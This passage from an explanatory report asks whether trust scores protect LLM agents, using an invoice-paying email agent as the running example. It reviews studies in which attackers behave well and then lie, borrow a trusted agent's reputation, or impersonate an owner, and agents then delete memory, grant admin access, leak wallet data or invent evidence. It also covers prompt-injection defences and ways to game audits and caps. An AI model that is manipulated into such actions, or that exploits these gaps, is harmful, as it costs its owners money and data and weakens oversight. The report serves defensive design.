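The clearest hint that agents trust familiar senders comes from the two Claude agents. A researcher discussed legitimate research with both, then asked each to move a file. One refused, but the other complied and later wrote that it had trusted the research context and "got comfortable" with small requests. Since the same model responded in opposite ways to the same person, familiarity alone did not decide the outcome. The agent's explanation is also weak evidence, because models' statements about trust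 matched their behaviour poorly in the tests by Buyl and colleagues.

An agent's unscored distrust of a sender can be lost when the sender moves to a new channel, as easily as a bad record is lost when a sender takes a new name. An agent called Ash had become suspicious of one researcher, and it detected the impersonation when he changed his display name to the owner's in the same channel. He then used that name to open a private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier exchange. Ash accepted him as the owner, deleted its memory files and gave him administrative access.

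### Borrowing another agent's reputation

An attacker may be able to use somebody else's relationship instead of building its own. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal network of more than 100 agents, which ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. Each agent acted for a person, and by the time of the tests the agents had weeks of shared history and reputations based on one another's votes.

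In one test, the attacker got a trusted agent to post a false accusation against another agent, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented further evidence. The attacker never posted anything, so its own reputation wasn't at risk.

Microsoft Research didn't repeat the test with an obscure agent as the accuser, so the trusted agent's reputation, the early votes and comments, or both may have caused the pile-on. In another test, a single message presented as a game got all six agents in a group to disclose private wallet data and pass the instructions on, which suggests that reputation was often unnecessary.

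Experience also made some agents more careful. After the attacks started a discussion about privacy, one agent wrote a manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. An agent that remembers past contacts may therefore become harder to fool, depending on what it learned from them.

### Harmless contact on its own

None of the agent studies varies only the number of earlier harmless contacts with a sender. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, ran a similar test on chat models. They placed made-up exchanges before a harmful request. In some of these, the assistant helped with a harmless request, and in others it helped with a harmful one. They then added more harmless exchanges while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed.

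Harmless exchanges made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B less likely to comply. They had no significant effect on OLMo 3.1 32B and made GPT-OSS-20B slightly more likely to comply. If the formula Dai and Patel fitted to their data holds for 98 harmless exchanges, that many would cut Gemma 4's odds of complying by about 60% and raise GPT-OSS-20B's by about 16%.

Training seems to explain part of the difference. An earlier version of OLMo became more compliant after harmless exchanges, but the effect disappeared after its developers trained it on comparisons between better and worse answers. Whether a long friendly history helps or hurts an attacker may therefore depend on the model.

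These models were fairly small and had no tools, and every conversation in this comparison included at least eight harmful exchanges. Each test also involved only a user in a single conversation, so the models had no sender to recognise. To test the email agent's case directly, researchers could send the same false invoice to two copies of an agent with memory, one of which had already received 98 harmless emails from that sender.

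## Do explicit trust scores protect language-model agents?

Trust scores help language-model agents resist a sender who misbehaves from the start. But they can be worse than having no scores if the sender behaves well at first and then lies, because an agent told to rely on scores will follow a liar who has earned a high one.

### Ten correct answers

The clearest evidence comes from *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026), which had groups of six agents answer multiple-choice questions, 100 about common sense and 100 about which software tool suits a request. Each agent answered alone, then spent ten rounds reading its neighbours' answers and reasoning, and could change its answer each round. One agent in each group was the attacker, which received a randomly chosen wrong answer for every question and instructions to defend it.

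The attack success rate here is the share of honest agents' answers that went from right to wrong by the last round. It covers only questions that all the honest agents got right when there was no attacker.

To protect the group, its owner gave each agent a trust score. Each agent first answered ten warm-up questions whose answers the owner knew. Its score was its accuracy squared, which widens the gap between reliable and unreliable agents, so eight right answers gave 0.64 and ten gave 1. The score then appeared beside everything the agent wrote, and the other agents were told to rank their peers by score and follow the highest-ranked ones, even against the majority. In the simplest version, the scores never changed after the warm-up.

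When an attacker lied from the start, it got a low trust score and the other agents mostly ignored it. Abedini and colleagues then tested an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and started lying afterward.

| Model | No scores | Frozen scores, attacker lies from the start | Frozen scores, attacker behaves well during warm-up | Scores updated after warm-up, attacker behaves well during warm-up |
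|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |

With GPT-OSS-120B, ten correct answers raised the attacker's success rate from 9% to 95%. The increase for Ministral-3-14B may be smaller than it looks, because the rate without scores is about 67%, not 49%, in more detailed results for what appears to be the same setting.

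### Why a gamed score did worse than no score

Without scores, the agents had to judge the attacker by its arguments, and most did this fairly well. The gamed score gave them a reason to trust the attacker without judging its arguments.

The trust scores alone don't explain the damage. Suppose each of the five honest agents got eight warm-up questions right. Together they would have a weight of 3.2 against the attacker's 1, so they would easily win a simple weighted vote. The attacker would have 24% of the total weight, compared with 17% if everyone counted equally. But the instructions also said that the highest-ranked agents should "dominate" the decision, which could turn a modest lead in the scores into control of the group. A milder instruction might have done less harm, but it might also have given less protection against the attacker who lied from the start.

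Abedini and colleagues also offer a theory of how much weight matters. They borrow a model from social science in which each agent's opinion is a mix of its starting view, its current view and its neighbours' views. If all N agents can talk to each other and the attacker never changes its mind, the attacker's share of the group's final average opinion is

1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / (N × (1 − ψ(1 − w)))

Here w is the share of attention the honest agents give the attacker, and ψ is how much of an honest agent's final opinion comes from the group instead of its own starting view. A trust score changes w, so it can reduce or increase the attacker's influence. With six agents and a ψ of 0.5, equal attention (w = 0.2) gives the attacker 31% of the final opinion. Cutting w to 0.05 reduces that to 21%, but raising w to 0.8 increases it to 54%.

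If all messages pass through a central agent and that agent is the attacker, w drops out of the formula, because the other agents have no other source of messages. Similarly, the email agent usually gets information about an invoice only from the sender who wants the money, so ranking that sender above or below other suppliers doesn't show whether the invoice is genuine.

### Random audits of trusted senders

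The last column of the table shows the results when the owner kept checking answers after the warm-up. The owner compared the agents' first answers with the correct ones on a random 20% of questions and adjusted the scores. The attacker couldn't predict which questions would be checked. The checks undid most of the damage, but with three of the five models the attacker still did better than it would have without scores.

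The scores adjusted gradually, so that one mistake didn't ruin an honest agent:

smoothed error = 0.8 × previous smoothed error + 0.2 × (result − score)

new score = score + 0.4 × smoothed error

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the smoothed error starts at zero, an attacker with a score of 1 who always lies drops to 0.92 after the first check, 0.78 after the second and 0.61 after the third. When one question in five is checked, the third check comes after about 15 questions on average. Until then, the attacker ranks above an honest agent who left the warm-up with 0.64.

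An attacker that lies less often does better. If it lies once and the owner checks that answer, its score falls to about 0.81 at worst and then recovers. Over time, the score settles around the agent's share of correct answers. An attacker that lies on one question in five, choosing the ones that matter most, therefore ends up scoring about the same as an honest agent that gets one in five wrong by mistake.

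Abedini and colleagues also tested a version without a warm-up, in which every agent started at 0.5 and the score changed only through random checks. This version helped four models against an attacker who always lied, but MiniMax-M2.5 did slightly worse with it than with no scores (0.16 compared with 0.10). They consider this version naturally resistant to gaming because it has no warm-up to exploit, but they didn't test it against an attacker who tells the truth for the first 50 questions, which would amount to a longer warm-up.

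For the email agent, a random audit would mean having a person review some invoices from trusted senders before payment. If the agent sent 20% of them for review, a false invoice for $5,000 would still have an 80% chance of being paid. An attacker who kept submitting such invoices would get an average of four paid, or $20,000, before one was reviewed.

Audits work better if the chance of a check depends on the amount. Suppose the agent sends an invoice for v dollars to a person with probability v/5,000, and always does so for $5,000 or more. An attacker who submits false invoices of the same size v will on average get this much before the first check:

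v × (1 − v/5,000) / (v/5,000) = 5,000 − v

An attacker who sends false $100 invoices would collect $4,900 on average before being caught, and one who sends $2,500 invoices would collect $2,500. Mixing invoice sizes doesn't raise the average above $5,000. An honest supplier who bills $100 a month would face a check about once every four years. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises a false invoice and that the company then blocks the sender. The limit applies to each account separately, so it doesn't stop Sybil attacks, in which one attacker uses many accounts. The chance of a check also must not fall as the trust score rises, or patient attackers would escape the audits meant for them.

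### How far the experiment applies

The experiment made the scores look worse than they might be in practice. The attacker knew exactly when the warm-up ended, which Abedini and colleagues call the worst case, and the agents were told to put the scores above everything else. Still, an attacker who writes to the email agent can learn a lot by trial and error, since the first invoice paid without questions shows that the sender has crossed the threshold.

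Two other features made the checks look more effective. The owner knew the right answers and could correct the scores before the next question, whereas a company may take a month to discover a false invoice. The attacker also lied on every question after the warm-up, so every check from then on was certain to catch a lie.

It is also doubtful that the scores stayed secret. Agents couldn't see their own scores, but they were told to write out the full ranking in their reasoning, which their neighbours then read, so the attacker could probably have learned its rank.

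The harm in the experiment was a wrong answer to a quiz question. None of the agents could pay money or delete anything, so the results don't show how often a gamed score would lead to a harmful action. A model might accept a top-ranked peer's answer about where to find jellyfish and still refuse to send that peer money.

### Judging messages as well as senders

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts by judging messages. It runs each one through a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and examines the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly it draws on each word. Six simple statistical models use patterns in these weights to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any estimate is too high, the system blocks the message.

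The filter caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages, depending on the attack, the task and how the agents were connected. It also flagged 7% to 10% of messages in attack-free runs where the agents had solved the problem correctly.

The system also keeps a record for each agent and removes any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. In the tests, this rule removed every attacker and no honest agents. But those attackers misbehaved persistently, which is the easiest pattern to catch.

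He and colleagues argue that the system would also expose an attacker who builds trust first, because even a short burst of malicious messages would show up in the record. They didn't test this, and their removal rule makes it unlikely. If an agent sends one message per query, the system removes it only if it flags 17 of the agent's 20 messages. An attacker could make every other message malicious indefinitely. With a detection rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, the system would flag about 47% of the attacker's messages, far below the 80% needed for removal. One malicious message after months of good ones would hardly change the record.

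The argument is stronger for the filter, which treats a sender's hundredth message like the first, so an attacker gains nothing by waiting to build up a good record. However, between 10% and 23% of malicious messages got through in the tests. A false invoice might get through more often, because it can be relevant, clear, consistent and well written, and only the company's own records would show that nobody ordered the goods.

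### More trust, more disclosure

A patient attacker builds up trust to exploit it. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) assigned trust directly instead of letting it build up. One agent held confidential information, such as the password to a warehouse, and another asked for help with a task. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Some prompts expressed this in words, for example by telling the agent that it trusted someone "very much" or not at all.

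They ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios and counted how often the agent revealed more than the task required. These are the rates with AgentScope, the main software framework in the study:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Every model disclosed more as trust increased, but disclosure also depended on the surrounding software. With the AutoGen framework, DeepSeek revealed too much in 38% of conversations even at the lowest trust level.

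The rates probably overstate the danger, because the measure was strict. In one scenario, the warehouse is on fire and an employee needs the password to help save the gold. Many sensible managers would hand it over, but an agent that did so could be counted as failing. Xu and colleagues also report that higher trust made the agents more successful at their tasks. But the reported success rates for Llama-3-8B are identical to its disclosure rates, so it's unclear whether success was measured separately.

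At the highest trust level, dividing the secret among several agents reduced Llama-3-8B's disclosure rate from 0.71 to 0.38. Instead adding a "guardian" agent to check replies before they went out reduced it to 0.36. Both remedies slightly increased the rate at the lowest trust level.

The agents had no memory or tools, and nobody had earned the trust. The study therefore can't show whether 98 polite emails would make an agent reveal more. It does suggest that if the email agent's software turned those emails into a "highly trusted" label, the label itself could make the agent less careful with secrets, including ones the owner never meant a high score to give access to.

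### Language models as judges of a record

Instead of using a fixed formula, an owner could also let a language model read a sender's history and decide how far to trust them. *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ratings that users of two Bitcoin trading sites had given one another. The model was given up to 50 ratings connected to a pair of users and had to predict whether one trusted the other.

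On data from the Bitcoin-Alpha site, DeepSeek-V3 achieved a macro F1 score of 0.609 after seeing only three worked examples. Macro F1 combines accuracy on trusted and distrusted users, and a perfect score is 1. The best conventional system scored 0.590 after training on most of the data. Both scores are modest, partly because the data contain few distrusted users to learn from.

Wang and colleagues then tampered with what the model read:

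| What the attacker changed | Score after the attack | Score with the researchers' defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | – |
| Reversed 30% of the ratings | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Reversed 30% and made them look recent | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Gave wrong answers in the three worked examples | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Changing the dates roughly doubled the damage. The models weighted recent behaviour so heavily that a few new ratings could outweigh the rest, as they can when a formula quickly discounts old ratings. The defence, which includes filtering the ratings by date, recovered much of the loss from the last two attacks but little from the first.

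These attackers could rewrite other people's ratings, which an outsider who only sends emails normally can't do. A patient attacker has less need to, since their genuine record is already spotless and recent. The study didn't include a patient attacker, and a model that reads only ratings would have little evidence of the attack. A model that could also read the emails might notice that a sender who had never sold the company anything was suddenly asking for $5,000.

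### Admitting information by task

*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) does not use the sender's record. At first, the system trusts only the user's request. When the agent reads a web page or an email, a small language model splits the text into pieces and marks each one as related or unrelated to the task. The system adds only the related pieces to the information that the agent may rely on, then judges the next text against all of that information. If a user asks the agent to log in to a website, for example, an emailed verification code is related, but a request in the same inbox to forward all messages is not.

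On AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 prompt-injection cases, this reduced the share of attacks that achieved their goal from 37.80% to 4.37% with GPT-4o. It also increased the share of tasks the agent completed. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success fell from 50.19% to 3.61%.

A sender gains nothing from patience under this rule, because months of polite emails don't make an unrelated instruction relevant. But the rule checks whether a text is relevant to the task, not whether it is true. If the owner asks the agent to pay this month's invoices, a false invoice is highly relevant. The email agent's standing instructions are also so broad that almost any request could count as related. Zhang and Lu tested planted instructions that diverted the agent from what its user wanted, which is a different problem from fraudulent requests of the kind the user expected.

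### What a fair test would need

To test whether a trust score protects an agent from a patient attacker, researchers would have to let the attacker know the scoring rule, take time to build up a record, and choose when to strike. Some requests would have to be worth far more than others, and harm should affect the score only after a realistic delay.

The test should also measure the total loss. An attacker who sends 98 harmless emails and one false invoice for $5,000 misbehaves in about 1% of messages. Another who adds $10 to each of 99 invoices misbehaves in every message but takes only $990. A per-message attack success rate would make the second attacker look far more dangerous.

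No published experiment with language-model agents appears to meet all these conditions. Kerr and Cohen's 2009 simulated marketplace comes closer than the recent work, but it had no language models.

| Study | Attacker knows the rule | Good behaviour before the attack | Stakes vary | Delay before the score reflects harm | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abedini and colleagues | Knows when warm-up ends | Ten questions | No | None on checked questions | Share of answers changed |
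| He and colleagues | No | None | No | None | Wrong or refused answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Knows that recent ratings count more | None | No | Not tested | Accuracy of the judge |
| Kerr and Cohen | No | 45 days in one strategy | Yes | 14 days | Attacker's profit |

For the email agent, researchers could simulate a year of correspondence with several hundred honest suppliers and a few attackers who have read the scoring rule. The company would compare payments with deliveries once a month. The researchers could then compare the total money lost and hours people spent on reviews with the totals for an agent that keeps no scores and has the same payment limit for everyone.

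## Should accumulated trust ever unlock a high-risk action?

Until someone runs such a test, the company's owner still has to decide what the email agent may do for a sender with a score of 0.99. The decision depends on how much the company could lose if the sender is an attacker, and on how certain the owner can be that the sender isn't one.

### How certain the owner has to be

Suppose that granting a request is worth B to the company if the request is honest and costs L if it is malicious. If p is the chance that it is malicious, granting it pays on average when

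(1 − p) × B > p × L

which rearranges to

p < B / (B + L)

With B at $10 and L at $100,000, the company should grant the request only if the chance of malice is below about 1 in 10,000.

B is easy to overestimate. If the agent doesn't pay an invoice automatically, a person can check it and pay it the next day, so the benefit of skipping the check is only the time saved. If a check takes $10 of someone's time, the agent should pay a $5,000 invoice unchecked only when the chance of malice is below 1 in 501. In the earlier example where one new sender in 100 was a patient attacker, that chance never fell below 1 in 100, however long the sender's record stayed clean. When nine in ten of the attackers were impatient, the chance was low enough after 40 clean messages but too high again after 100.

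### The rule of three

The rule of three is a rough guide to how long a clean record has to be. If something hasn't happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. An event with chance p has probability (1 − p)^n of not happening in n trials, which drops to 5% when n × p is about 3. At any higher rate, the event would probably have happened at least once.

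Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean contacts, or 120 years at one per working day. The 98 clean contacts behind a score of 0.99 rule out only rates above about 3%. At a 3% rate, skipping a $10 check is justified only if it puts no more than roughly $320 at risk.

The 95% standard is stricter than necessary, because the decision rule uses the average chance of a bad contact. After n clean contacts, the basic score puts that chance at 1/(n + 2), so about 10,000 clean contacts would be enough, which would still take 40 years.

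Both figures assume the sender's behaviour is stable and past contacts resemble the current one. Neither assumption holds for a patient attacker, who could spend $300 on 30,000 messages at a cent each to steal $100,000.

### Letting enough evidence unlock anything

Some designers would still let a good enough record unlock any action. A new bookkeeper, for example, starts with petty cash and may be running the payroll five years later. Banks also extend trust this way, and they don't need 30,000 payments from one customer because they can look up how often thousands of similar customers defaulted. A platform that ran email agents for many companies could pool its records in the same way.

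Checking everything also takes effort, and the checks may not be very good. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. How closely people examined an agent's requests depended partly on time pressure, and the researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's proper limits. A tired reviewer might well approve the same false invoice that a manipulated trust score lets through.

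Several recent proposals take this approach. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies a policy that moves a running agent between levels of authority as its condition changes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes "graduated authority", in which low-trust agents face spending caps and mandatory oversight while reputable ones work with minimal intervention.

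The comparison with people leaves out most of what makes trusting them safe. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that organisations give trusted insiders a lot of authority, but within a wider system of controls. The bookkeeper has a contract, a manager, an auditor and a known home address, while the only basis for trusting the stranger is a record of 98 polite emails. Pooled statistics about past senders can't replace these controls, because an attacker who knows what a safe sender looks like can imitate one.

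A good reputation can also make cheating more tempting. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent whose reputation brings it more business, which raises both what it would lose by cheating and what it could steal. In a simplified version of the model, an agent handles $1,000 of clients' money per period, could steal all of it once, and earns a 5% fee if it stays honest. If it values next period's income at 99% of this period's, honesty is worth $50/(1 − 0.99), or $5,000, which is more than it could steal. If it values next period's income at only 90%, honesty is worth $500, and it gains more by stealing. Doubling the agent's business doubles the difference in either case, so more trust gives a patient agent more reason to stay honest but makes one that is about to leave more dangerous.

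Tomašev and colleagues would use reputation to grant standing permissions for routine tasks that do little harm and are easy to reverse, but not for high-stakes tasks. For those, they want permission granted only when needed and only for that task, with human approval where appropriate. They also note that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, which is another example of value imbalance.

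### Letting trust save time but grant nothing

A stricter view is that a good record may make dealings smoother but should never give a sender authority. The agent could reply to a trusted sender sooner, stop asking for details it already has, and put the sender's invoices first in the review queue. Paying an invoice would still require the owner's approval or a rule the owner had set.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives the basic reason: "reputation is retrospective while damage is prospective". Lowering a score afterwards doesn't bring the money back. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, add that good performance is evidence of competence, not of security. An agent that has completed every task may still be vulnerable to prompt injection. They also object that the evidence often comes from the party that would gain from it. They are writing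 about agents that change as they learn, but the objection applies even more strongly to the email agent's senders, because each sender produces its entire clean record itself.

This view also copes well with stolen accounts. A thief who takes over a trusted supplier's mailbox gets a quick answer but no money.

If saving time can include skipping the review, a high trust score can get an invoice paid without anyone's approval. Using trust to save time is then no different from using it to unlock high-risk actions. To keep the two distinct, a policy that uses trust only to save time has to forbid the score from changing which actions go ahead without approval.

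Checking every invoice gets expensive when the sums are small. If the company receives 200 invoices a month and each check costs $10, the checks cost $24,000 a year. An owner who expected to lose less than that to fraud could reasonably skip the checks and accept the losses. The reviewer would also be giving the invoices little attention by the end of the month.

### Letting trust widen permissions up to a limit

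A compromise is to let trust widen a sender's permissions up to an exposure limit, which is a cap on the total harm the sender could cause before the owner would notice. Similarly, a bank may raise a credit card customer's limit after a year of prompt payments, but it won't offer unlimited credit, however good the customer's record.

Zhang and Zhang propose a similar scheme for agents, in which the user sets a ceiling when first granting permission. Good performance can activate more of the permissions below the ceiling, but only the user can raise it. They argue that if an agent can produce the qualifying evidence on its own, the ceiling is the only real security guarantee. The email agent's owner should therefore assume that an attacker will reach the ceiling, and set it low enough that the company could tolerate the resulting loss.

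Criminals have long exploited credit limits through bust-out fraud, in which they build up credit in order to default. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes fraudsters who invent a person, often by combining a real Social Security number with a false name. They make small purchases and pay them off for months or years, then spend up to the limit and vanish. In an illustrative case in the Federal Reserve's *Payment Default Scheme*, a fraudster prepares her false identity about five years ahead. Industry estimates put US lenders' losses from such identities at $6 billion in 2016, averaging $15,000 per case. Conventional fraud models missed 85% to 95% of the applicants who were probably fake.

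So a credit limit caps the loss from each false identity if the bank calculates it correctly, although it doesn't stop patient attackers. The Federal Reserve shows how a fraudster can turn a $20,000 limit into a $40,000 loss by spending $20,000, paying it off with a fake cheque and spending another $20,000 before the cheque bounces. The email agent would make the same mistake if it restored a sender's allowance before anyone had confirmed that the goods arrived.

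A limit on each identity also doesn't limit the total damage one person can do with many identities. *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office in New Jersey, describes a ring that allegedly created more than 7,000 false identities and obtained over 25,000 credit cards. The alleged losses come to roughly $29,000 per false identity. According to prosecutors, the ring also shortened the wait to build credit by having sham companies send false information to the credit bureaus.

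### Starting small

Economists have studied how quickly the stakes in a relationship should rise. *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses a game in which one party chooses the stakes in each period and the other either cooperates or betrays. A betrayal ends the game, and both the gain and the damage are proportional to the stakes. Low stakes at the start can induce bad partners to betray while they can do little harm. But if the stakes are about to jump, a bad partner will wait until they do before betraying.

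For the email agent, this limits how fast a sender's allowance can grow. An attacker who can take E today or a larger sum E′ in the next period will strike today only if

E ≥ δ × E′

where δ is again the attacker's discount factor. If δ is 0.99 per working day, the allowance can grow by about 1% a day without making it worthwhile to wait. Growing from $100 to $5,000 at that rate takes about 390 working days, or more than a year and a half. If the attacker is perfectly patient, δ is 1 and any increase is worth waiting for. Slow growth therefore flushes out impatient attackers, and the ceiling has to deal with the rest.

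In Watson's earlier paper *Starting Small and Commitment*, honest partners can establish cooperation by starting small, however pessimistic they are about each other at first. Hua and Watson also cite laboratory experiments in which people who could choose the stakes built trust by raising them gradually. But in Hua and Watson's game the victim learns of a betrayal at once, whereas the company may take a month to notice a false invoice.

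### Making the attack unprofitable

The exposure limit can do more than bound the loss. If it is low enough, the attack doesn't pay.

Let E be the most that one identity could take before the company noticed, and D what its holder would forfeit when the company did. An attacker with m linked identities gains at most the sum of the Es and loses the sum of the Ds, so the attack is unprofitable if

E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₘ ≤ D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₘ

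The company can't tell which identities belong together, but the condition holds for any group if E is no larger than D for each sender. Alternatively, the company can put all the senders who have forfeited nothing under one shared cap. Scores alone don't solve this problem. In tests of their AgentValve payment system, Zhang and colleagues compared it with two policies that set spending by pooled ratings. With 10,000 fake identities, those policies allowed 10,000 times the exposure of one identity.

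The right-hand side should include only losses that an attacker would certainly suffer. An attacker may have no future business to lose, so a deposit is the safest thing to count.

In the email agent's case, suppose a supplier leaves a $2,000 deposit and the company compares payments with deliveries every 20 working days. The most the agent should pay that supplier without review is

daily cap = deposit / working days until the company would notice = $2,000 / 20 = $100

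If the company made the comparison every five working days, the cap could rise to $400. An attacker with 100 accounts could take $200,000 in either case, but would forfeit $200,000 in deposits and so gain nothing from months of correspondence. With the same caps and no deposits, the attacker would keep the whole $200,000.

The calculation assumes that the company recognises every fraud. If it recognises only four in five, an attacker expects to forfeit $1,600, and the monthly cap of $100 a day should fall to $80 a day. An attacker can also repeat an unrecognised fraud the next month. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentValve limits the risk at one moment, not the total lost over time. The company also has to keep the deposit until it has checked the last payment, or a sender could withdraw the money and then cheat.

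Deposits on this scale are a burden. Under Gatta and colleagues' formula, an agent that could steal everything it handles, earns a 5% fee and loses 1% by tying up its money would need to deposit about 96% of the amount. This calculation leaves out the agent's future income, the effort that honest work takes and the cost of starting again, so the true figure could be quite different. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), which models insurance for AI agents' transactions, assumes that 90% of merchants would post a negligible deposit but only 10% would post the full value, and that half the buyers whose merchants refuse would go ahead anyway. On those assumptions, demanding full deposits would leave 45% of transactions unprotected. The percentages are guesses, but reluctance to put up money in advance is a familiar problem with small suppliers.

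A full deposit also makes the trust score unnecessary, because a stranger who has left $2,000 is no more dangerous than a supplier of ten years' standing who has left the same. The score is useful for exposure that no deposit covers. The owner might accept a combined loss of up to $500 a month from all senders with uncovered exposure, and use their scores to decide whose requests can count against that limit. The company then loses at most $500 a month, however cleverly an attacker games the scores and however many accounts they use.

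### Sorting the agent's actions

Money is unusually easy to cap. The agent's other actions differ in how much harm they could do, whether the company could undo that harm, and how soon anyone would notice.

| Action | Possible harm | Can the company undo it? | When would it notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about opening hours | Very small | Yes, with a correction | Within days |
| Pay a $50 invoice into a known account | Small | Sometimes | Within a month |
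| Pay a $5,000 invoice into a known account | Large | Seldom | Within a month |
| Replace a supplier's bank details | All later payments to that supplier | Only for future payments | When the real supplier complains |
| Send a confidential document | Possibly very large | No | Perhaps never |

The three views disagree about what a trust score may change for each action:

| Action | Enough evidence unlocks anything | Trust only saves time | Trust counts up to a limit |
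|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Speed of reply | Speed of reply | Speed of reply |
| Pay $50 | Whether anyone reviews it | Place in the review queue | Whether anyone reviews it, within the cap |
| Pay $5,000 | Whether anyone reviews it | Place in the review queue | Place in the queue, unless a deposit covers the sum |
| Replace bank details | Whether anyone reviews it | Place in the review queue | Place in the review queue |
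| Send a confidential document | Whether anyone reviews it | Place in the review queue | Place in the review queue |

For small payments, the exposure limit looks like the best of the three. It spares the reviewer the dullest work and limits the loss from a gamed score to what the company has agreed to risk. Documents and bank details need the stricter treatment because the owner can't put a figure on E. A leaked customer list might earn a thief $500 and cost the company $50,000, so a deposit large enough to deter the thief wouldn't cover the damage. It might not deter a competitor who wanted to hurt the company.

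Under this division, accumulated trust unlocks small payments but never a high-risk action. The cap stops those payments from adding up to a large one.

### Emergencies

Urgent requests can make the decision rule too permissive. Suppose a supplier writes that it will hold back a delivery unless the company pays $5,000 today, and missing the delivery would cost the company $2,000. The rule then allows payment if the chance of malice is below 2,000/7,000, or about 29%, which almost any sender would satisfy.

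But the sender is the one claiming the emergency, and Shapira and colleagues showed that an agent can give in to someone who says he is in a hurry. A claim of urgency should therefore raise the estimated chance of malice as well as the estimated benefit of paying. The owner should count an emergency only if the company's own records confirm it, for example by showing that the company is about to run out of the parts being ordered.

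*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends requiring the owner's explicit approval before any irreversible or high-value transaction. It also suggests cancellation periods for large commitments, though it notes that these work only at human speed, and a thief can move money on within minutes. For emergencies, it is better to have a person who can approve payments out of hours. Meanwhile, the agent can take protective steps, such as pausing a payment, at almost anyone's request, because a mistaken pause is easy to undo.

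### Long-standing suppliers

Making a supplier of ten years wait for a review feels absurd, and that feeling is partly justified. After 500 honest invoices, the rule of three puts the rate of bad ones below 0.6%. At that rate, skipping a $10 check would be worthwhile if the possible loss were under about $1,660. Such a supplier also has real business to lose by cheating.

The larger danger is that someone else is now writing in the supplier's name. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends escalating a payment to a person when the other party is new or the amount is unusual. Zhang and Zhang would attach to each permission a list of the changes that leave it in force. Any other change would suspend the permission, even if the request is small. For a supplier, new bank details would be the obvious change to leave off the list.

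The agent could then pay an established supplier its usual amounts into its usual account. A thief who took over the supplier's email account would gain nothing, since the money would still go to the supplier. The supplier could pad its invoices, but it would risk losing a ten-year customer for a few hundred dollars.

### Many small actions

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that a cap on each action doesn't limit the total. If the agent paid every invoice of up to $50 and had no other limit, an attacker could send 100 a day and collect $100,000 in 20 working days. According to the Federal Reserve, card fraudsters already use this method. Many banks automatically settle disputed charges below a certain sum, so fraudsters work out that sum and dispute amounts just under it.

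The paper on finance therefore adds a ceiling on the total. It would also rate actions that don't involve money, such as changes to data sharing, by severity so that they count towards the same ceiling. Where a firm runs several agents on one model, the paper recommends monitoring their combined total, because one fault could affect them all at once. For the email agent, a company-wide cap of $1,000 a day would limit losses to $20,000 a month even if every sender were an attacker. Someone could deliberately use up the cap to delay honest suppliers, but the suppliers' invoices would only go to a person for review.

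Severity ratings help less with documents. Ten files that each look harmless might together reveal what the company pays all its suppliers, and adding up their low ratings wouldn't show that risk.

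## What else can authorise a high-risk request?

A supplier that the company has paid for three years emails the agent to say it has changed banks and wants future payments sent to a new account. The email passes authentication and the supplier's trust score is 0.99, but both would also be true if a thief were writing from the supplier's mailbox. Permission for the change has to come from something a sender can't build up over time or steal along with an email account.

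### Planning before reading

The task that the owner gave the agent can authorise a high-risk request. If software fixes the steps of the task before the agent reads any outside text, an email can't add new ones. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025).

Suppose the owner tells the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. Going by the description that Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL would handle the task roughly like this:

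1. A planning model reads the owner's request, but no emails, and writes a short program: find the latest invoice, extract the amount and account number, and pay.
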